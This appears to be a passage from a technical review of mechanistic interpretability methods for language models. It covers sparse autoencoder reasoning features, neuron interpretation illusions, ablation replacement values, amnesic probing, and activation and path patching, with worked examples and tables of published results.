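Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this result, using a simplified model of an SAE. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. SAE training penalises the sum of the feature activations, with a weight $\lambda$. In this model, the best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and there are 100 other directions. The cue keeps 0.8 of its value. Each of the other coordinates has a typical size of 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the SAE retains only about 1 per cent of the squared length of $g$. The argument assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, so it shows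 how SAEs could miss reasoning but is not evidence that they do.

### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is active on reasoning, inactive on ordinary text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stable when the reasoning is reworded. They call this definition "intentionally strict".

Some of the published counterexamples are weak. The bookshelf instructions involve working out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning, such as one that states that generative AI is advancing rapidly when the original describes the writer thinking through the current state of AI research. Other counterexamples are convincing, including the reworded division problem. Another feature, active on text about breaking a problem into parts, also responded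 strongly to a notice that a software update had reorganised a settings menu.

Even good features sometimes fail to activate when they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and measured how often the feature was active on them. The average was 92 to 94 per cent for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 85 to 87 per cent for those with about a million. Human judges compared the new texts with the original examples and rated 79 per cent of those that did not activate the feature "indistinguishable", close to the 83 per cent for those that did.

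If a good feature misses 10 per cent of paraphrases at random, a search of ten rounds, or 50 paraphrases, has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least three failures and rejecting it. But Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75 per cent of those searches finished within two rounds, or ten paraphrases. The chance of three or more random failures in ten paraphrases is only 7 per cent, so random misses probably explain few of the rejections. The comparison is rough, because Gemini's paraphrases were meant to avoid the original wording, whereas the texts in Tian and colleagues' study could imitate it. Running the same search on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often it rejects a good one.

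Whether the definition is too strict also depends on the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that controls should hold constant whatever the claim requires to be constant, so a feature for a particular word need not keep responding when the wording changes. The definition is reasonable for testing whether a feature represents reasoning independently of its wording, but too strict for testing whether a feature has anything to do with reasoning.

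Ma and colleagues accept this limit and do not rule out features that respond to both a stock phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning information that is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing features linked to reasoning also sharply reduced the model's use of mathematical notation. This gives some support to the idea of mixed features, although general damage to the model could have the same effect. A single token may also be too small a unit of analysis. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), features of token-level SAEs predicted most properties of a whole reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistical baselines did.

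### The BERT neuron illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) describes a similar problem with interpreting neurons by reading the sentences that activate them most. The paper examined neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT. Its top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top Wikipedia sentences were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each dataset on its own would have supported a different, confident interpretation.

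The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both judges found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly selected sentences. However, they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets of top examples for random directions in activation space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

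Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. Each dataset covers a narrow and distinctive part of English, so its top sentences come from a different region of activation space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. People also vary in how readily they see patterns: one judge found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 30 in 52. Some directions can still have a stable meaning, since the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in all four datasets.

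They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by checking that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text. Ma and colleagues found that the choice of dataset still matters for SAE features. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for their two reasoning datasets.

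### Descriptions written by language models

Researchers now often have a language model describe a feature from its top examples. An early project used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well it predicted activations on ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted the description, and separately searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron. Only 64 per cent of the fitting words activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the activating words fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

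The original scores missed these errors because ten excerpts rarely include a difficult case. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, five random excerpts have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. Someone who writes test sentences from the description will find the error almost immediately.

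Later evaluations use more demanding examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one language model to write descriptions and another to test them on separate articles. The test examples include weak activations as well as strong ones. They also include harder negatives, texts where a similar feature is active but the one under test is not, because a vague description will wrongly fit them.

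### What the component drives

These experiments show what activates a component, but not how the component affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that what activates an SAE feature often doesn't match its effect on the output. They scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how closely the words that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes, and on whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce the promoted words. Features rarely scored highly on both.

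One of their features responds to the word "primary" but has almost no tendency to make the model write it. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Describing it as a "primary" detector would therefore lead a researcher to look for the wrong effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war". In their tests, descriptions based on activating inputs generally better predicted what activates a feature, while descriptions based on its effect on output words better predicted what amplifying it does. Combining the two usually worked best.

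This also limits what Ma and colleagues' input tests show about reasoning. A feature that detects only the word "wait" could still affect reasoning if it makes the model write "wait" and then check its work. In a small steering study, they separately amplified each of the top three features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B by adding its direction to the activations. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent.

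Their abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 24 percentage points. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent on GPQA, so a score of 13.6 per cent suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. They tried only one strength, twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A disruption of that size provides little evidence about what the feature does at its normal level.

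## Removing a component

Ablation tests whether a network needs a feature at its normal level by removing that feature. If a behaviour then fails, the feature is necessary for that behaviour.

An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value on every input, and its effect is the average change in the output. Calling this "removal" is imprecise because later layers still receive a value from the component, and the result can depend on that value.

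### Four replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacement values and proposes a new one. In the table, $a(x)$ is the component's activation on input $x$, and $L(r, x)$ is the distance between the network's normal output on $x$ and its output when the component is set to $r$.

| Method | Replacement value | Average $L$ for unit B | Average $L$ with B shifted by 10 |
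|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ | 0.76 | 20.6 |
| Mean | $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i)$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Resample | $r = a(x')$, with $x'$ a random other input | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Optimal | $r = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(c, x_i)$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last two columns show each method applied to unit B of the toy network, where half the sentences have plural subjects. In the first of these columns, B is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $m = 4B - 2$. In the second, B is 11 for plural and 10 for singular, and $m = 4B - 42$, so the network's normal behaviour is the same. $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

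Zero ablation tests how the network performs without any of the component's contribution, including any constant part that later layers rely on. In the original toy network, 0 is also the code for a singular subject, so the ablation makes the network treat every plural sentence as singular. In the shifted version, 0 is far outside B's usual range, and $m$ falls to −42, a score that no sentence would produce.

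Zero ablation can create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that ordinary inputs do not produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may reveal little about the component's normal role. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a drop in performance after zero ablation could come from the unit's importance or from the unnatural state. The risk depends on how unusual zero is for the component. Most SAE features are zero on most inputs, but an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation. The two losses correlated at about 0.99 in models whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages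 often were not.

Mean ablation tests whether the network's performance depends on the component varying between inputs. It preserves any signal that the component produces on every input in the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters. A head's average output over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences includes any signal common to all such sentences, while its average over ordinary text mostly would not. The mean is often closer to the component's usual values than zero is, but it can still be a value the component never takes. For example, a component that outputs 0 on half of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in an image network. That network set all negative activations to zero, so zero was probably a common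 value.

Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input. The network does produce this value on that other input, but it can conflict with everything else in the current run. For example, one head might carry names from a sentence about Alice and Bob while the other heads process Mary and John. Resampling therefore measures how much wrong information from the component hurts performance, which is often more than missing information would. In the toy network, resampling reverses the choice of verb half the time.

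Li and Janson call losing information about the current input "deletion" and inserting misleading information "spoofing". Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. It tests how well the rest of the network could perform with no information from the component about the current input. No other input-independent replacement can do less damage on average, because the expected damage of a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

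Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The constant can still bias the model towards answers that are common in the dataset, and it may be a value that the component never takes. Since researchers fit the constant to data, they need separate inputs to measure the damage from removing the component.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured by the older methods, which follows if importance means the damage that remains even with the best constant. The simpler methods are less misleading for ranking components than these percentages suggest. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual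 ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

### A conclusion that depends on the replacement

In a small, single-author 2026 study of one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the choice of replacement value for an ablated attention head reversed the conclusion. The study trained an SAE on layer 12 and found a feature that is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. It then ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time, on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, to find which head drives the feature. Setting head 3 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, which suggests that the head drives the feature, but setting it to its mean raised the activation by 7 per cent, which suggests that it doesn't.

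The author trusted the second result because a head output of exactly zero is off-distribution. But the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 detects repetition and responds about equally to all of them, the mean preserves its response and the ablation won't show the head's effect. Alternatively, head 3 may add the same constant to the feature on any text. Ablating with a mean taken over ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations, since the feature should fall if the head detects repetition and barely change if it adds a constant.

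In the same study, ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30 per cent with either replacement, so that result was less fragile. Running both methods takes little extra work, and when their results differ, the cause is often the constant part of the component's output.

### Specific damage and general damage

Even with a sensible replacement value, a drop in performance doesn't show that the component has a special role in the behaviour. Removing a component that every task depends on will also damage subject-verb agreement. One check is to ablate other components that resemble the candidate. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure of necessity:

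$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{candidate}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{candidate}}$ is the accuracy after ablating the candidate components, and $\text{acc}_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy after ablating an equally large random set of components of the same types. If an intact model scores 90 per cent, and ablating the candidates lowers this to 50 per cent while ablating the random set lowers it to 80 per cent, necessity is 0.33.

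Comparing an ablation with a random one can change how strong the result looks. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1 per cent of the neurons in a Llama-3 model, chosen for their response to grammatical categories, changed the part of speech of the next word 41.2 per cent of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only 3.6 per cent of the time. By contrast, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the units chosen for their response to syntax lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent, while mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole 7.88 per cent drop to the chosen units' role in syntax.

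*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) simulates aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, by disturbing units that screening had linked to language. Disturbing the same number of random units matched the overall error pattern of patients with aphasia just as well, so the match did not depend on the language-linked units in particular.

The random set should resemble the candidates in layer and activation size as well as number. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage, which is a reason to match layer by layer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, using five random sets with the same distribution across layers. On activation size, Hanna and colleagues criticise a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which chose "language network"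 neurons by how differently they responded to sentences and lists of non-words, then set them to zero. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. These neurons are likely to show large differences between any two groups of texts. Disturbing them can ruin a model's performance on everything, and a random set would contain few of them.

Removing a component can do more damage than matched random removals even if the component isn't specific to the ability being tested. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a targeted lesion to one set of attention weights in Gemma-3-1B shortened the average reply by about 90 per cent, while matched random lesions left reply length almost unchanged. A model that barely writes will fail nearly any language test, so this result shows that the weights matter but is weak evidence that they support any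 particular ability.

### Testing other behaviours

To check for this, researchers also measure behaviours that the component should not affect. Li and Subramani did so for six tasks, including arithmetic, IOI and science questions, in five models. For each task, they selected the components with the largest estimated effects on most of 1,000 examples. They then zeroed the components chosen for one task and measured accuracy on all six, using separate examples.

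When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), ablating the chosen sets did more damage than ablating random ones on five of the six tasks. Yet ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's set, depending on the method used to estimate effects. For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Heads and blocks seem too coarse to separate these tasks, because the sets chosen for different tasks share many MLP blocks.

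If ablating a component damages arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, the component may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may just be more sensitive to any damage. To rule out the second explanation, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs arithmetic much more than grammar and another does the reverse. A difference in sensitivity can't explain both results.

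In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching to choose the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model performed each of the other tasks.

| Neurons chosen for a task in | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
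|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The kinds of error also differed. Models with lesioned language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, while those with lesioned physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

The replacement values in the main experiment could have made the neurons look more specific than they are. Han and colleagues took them from an alternative version of the same problem, such as one with a ploughed field instead of a calm lake. A grammar neuron may have almost the same activation on both versions, so replacing its value could have little effect even if the neuron matters for grammar. Mean and zero ablation don't have this weakness, and they gave similar results. The evidence for specificity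 is therefore fairly strong, although the two abilities could still share components despite the double dissociation.

### Selectivity and importance

Screens choose components that respond selectively to a property, so it matters whether selective components are also important ones. Researchers first examined this in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective a unit is for one class of image with the index

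$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three networks and recorded how much the error on test images grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship within later layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

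Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and 15 per cent on bedrooms. Damage to one class in 365 barely changes the average. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop on the worst-affected class. Taking the worst of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, but chance wouldn't explain why the affected classes so often matched what the unit responded to.

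Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image networks with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, reducing the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity harmed performance in every network. So these networks could do well with much less selectivity than they normally learn, but a normally trained network may still depend on the selective units it has.

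Removing a component from a language model can also have a specific effect but little overall effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in IOI sentences. Removing one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its preferred name was the right answer, and had essentially no effect on other sentences. Removing 15 of them together lowered the average logit difference overall only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4 per cent of the prompts correctly, so it could do the task without them.

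A single neuron's measured importance may be too noisy to compare with its selectivity. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scores how much each neuron matters for reasoning on two separate halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. For single neurons, even a perfect correlation between selectivity and true importance would therefore be measured as only about 0.33 on the full data, by the reasoning Vul and colleagues applied to brain scans. Larger groups can be measured more reliably, but a group's effect doesn't show what each member does. The effect of ablating a group of 100 had the opposite sign to the sum of its members' separate effects in 90 per cent of cases.

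The evidence from language models also depends on how researchers choose the neurons. Han and colleagues report that choosing neurons by differences in activation produced a causal effect for language but mixed results for reasoning. The neurons they chose themselves, by estimated effect on the answer, were specific in all four domains. The two approaches used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that attribution patching uses information about the output that activation scores lack.

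### Removing information instead of a unit

Information such as a word's part of speech is often spread across many neurons, so removing any one of them leaves most of it in place. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced, removes the information from the whole activation vector. For a property with two values, the first step is to train a linear probe with weights $w$ on the activation vector $h$. The next is to delete the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

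$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

A new probe can often still find the property in $h'$ using a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the edited vector through the rest of the network and measure the network's performance.

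"Amnesic Probing" tested the removal of six properties from the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with 94 per cent accuracy before any removal (it could see the words it was predicting). A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, yet deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Deleting information about whether a word was part of the name of a person, place or organisation lowered BERT's accuracy to 83 per cent. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy fell after removal, though six properties are few for estimating a correlation.

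Deleting many directions would harm a network whatever they contained. INLP deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space to remove dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical relation to another word. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the network the correct labels and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. For dependency labels it recovered only to 74 per cent, so the procedure had probably removed other useful information as well.

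Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and tried two methods that are more precise. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE also uses the labels to find what to remove, and it is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

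| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7% / 12% | 12% / 56% | 62% / 90% |
| INLP, repeated | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean projection | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results provide no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than the control. The effects were also far smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

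The newer results still don't isolate grammar completely. In a breakdown by word type, most of the damage was to conjunctions, determiners and pronouns. These classes contain few words, so knowing a word's class greatly narrows down which word it is, and removing information about the class may remove much of the information about the word itself. All three methods also leave behind any information that a linear probe can't read.

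The random control has also become easier to pass. Removing 12 to 45 random directions lowered performance by less than half a percentage point, probably because random directions contain little of what the network uses. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as the targeted ones but carry information about an unrelated property.

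## Transplanting activations between inputs

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes, so it doesn't show which part the network needed. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a component's activation might reflect the language of the text, the kind of fact or the particular landmark. Activation patching can separate these by replacing the activation with one from an input that differs in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those that deal with the language.

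### The patching procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the network. Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a corrupted prompt with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Let $m$ be the logit difference, always taken as "Mary" minus "John". To test head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, a researcher would follow these steps:

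1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the output of head 8.6.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $m$.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 8.6 with the saved one. All later layers recompute their activations from this altered state.
4. Compare $m$ in the patched run with $m$ in the ordinary corrupted run.

The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

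| Run | m |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | +3 |
| Corrupted prompt | −3 |
| Corrupted prompt, head 8.6 from the clean run | −1 |
| Corrupted prompt, an unrelated head from the clean run | −3 |

Patching head 8.6 closes 2 points of the 6-point gap in $m$ between the prompts. The corrupted prompt still has Mary giving the drink, but the name movers, which come after layer 8, now receive part of the clean signal to avoid "John" and shift some of their attention back to "Mary".

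### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, given the rest of that run. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, as in the definition of the indirect effect, tests whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call these "denoising" and "noising", and warn that they are not symmetric.

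Suppose that a component C depends on A and B, which both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone, in either direction, leaves one of them at 1 and the other at 0. The direction determines whether the researcher compares this mixed state with the clean run or the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | C on clean / corrupted input | C in the mixed state | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
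|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 / 0 | 0 | No effect | Full loss |
| C = A OR B | 1 / 0 | 1 | Full recovery | No effect |
| C = A + B | 2 / 0 | 1 | Half recovery | Half loss |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this to circuits built from such arrangements. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, and patching clean activations into the corrupted run does the reverse. Both directions fully recover additive gates. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss important components. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the backup name movers form an OR-like arrangement with the name movers, so breaking the name movers alone does little damage.

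Restoration tests also favour late components. In a hypothetical network from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". When the corrupted inputs are random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Breaking either one removes the prediction. The neuron can restore it alone because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Similarly, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer restores any next-word prediction perfectly, without showing where the network computed it.

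### What the corrupted input tests

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can find, since a component with the same activation on both prompts will show no effect. The table lists some corruptions of the clean prompt, in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives the drink. Most come from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching traces |
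|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Its identity, with position fixed |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | Its position, with identity fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | Anything that depends on the names |

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words, the vectors that represent those words at the network's input. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method to study factual recall and concluded that it is concentrated in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, using both noise and matched replacements such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16,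 two to five times as high as the peak with replacement, which hardly stood out.

Part of the original peak also came from restoring several adjacent layers at once, which typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. The effect is therefore a property of the group of layers rather than of any single layer.

Zhang and Nanda examined why the two methods disagree on IOI. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the indirect object. When a replacement reversed the roles of the two names, the name movers' attention followed the new roles. When noise was added to the repeated name, their attention was split almost evenly between the two names, with 26 per cent on the indirect object and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement,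 but only about half of it after noise.

They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, but call their evidence tentative. The noise may also have reached the name movers by routes that bypass the S-inhibition heads. Either way, noise disturbs more than the fact under study. However, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise in some arithmetic tasks, so noise does not always exaggerate them.

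The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda corrupted. Patching missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. They recommend using matched replacements wherever possible and trying several choices of which words to corrupt.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer matched prompts, and note that a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. They suggest exploring with prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which helps identify what each component tracks. Once there is a proposed circuit to confirm, they suggest prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

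### Patching a single connection

An ordinary patch to head 8.6 affects every later component that uses its output. Path patching restricts the change to one receiving component. To measure how head 8.6 affects the logit difference through name mover 9.6, Wang and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Run the network on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with head 8.6 set to its corrupted activation and every other head held at its clean activation. Save the activation that head 9.6 would have had.
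3. Run the clean prompt again with head 9.6 set to that saved activation, let the later layers recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from 8.6 to 9.6 that passes through another head. The method does not fix the MLP layers, so the "connection" still includes routes through them.

Path patching can distinguish arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has no effect if A works entirely through B.

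*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. Zhang and Nanda missed some heads in the IOI circuit when they used ordinary patching, and concluded that it was not enough to find the whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) that even a well-isolated effect may change when another head changes, and that patching one site at a time generally cannot test for this.

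### Patching one direction, and how it can mislead

A head or layer may carry several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes transplant only the part of its activation that lies along one direction. Let $h$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch, $h'$ the activation in the source run, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

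Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust $v$ until the patch produces the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

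$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

Without patching, only unit 3 determines the output. Unit 1 varies with $x$ but has no influence on the output, and unit 2 could influence the output but is always 0. Suppose $x$ is 1 in the receiving run and 5 in the source run. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes $h$ from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had transplanted unit 3. The patch leaves unit 3 unchanged and instead uses the information in unit 1 to activate unit 2.

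Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position in the first clause, and the name mover heads use this signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between prompts with the two names in opposite order. If the logit difference falls by more than 100 per cent, the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

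| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part of that direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

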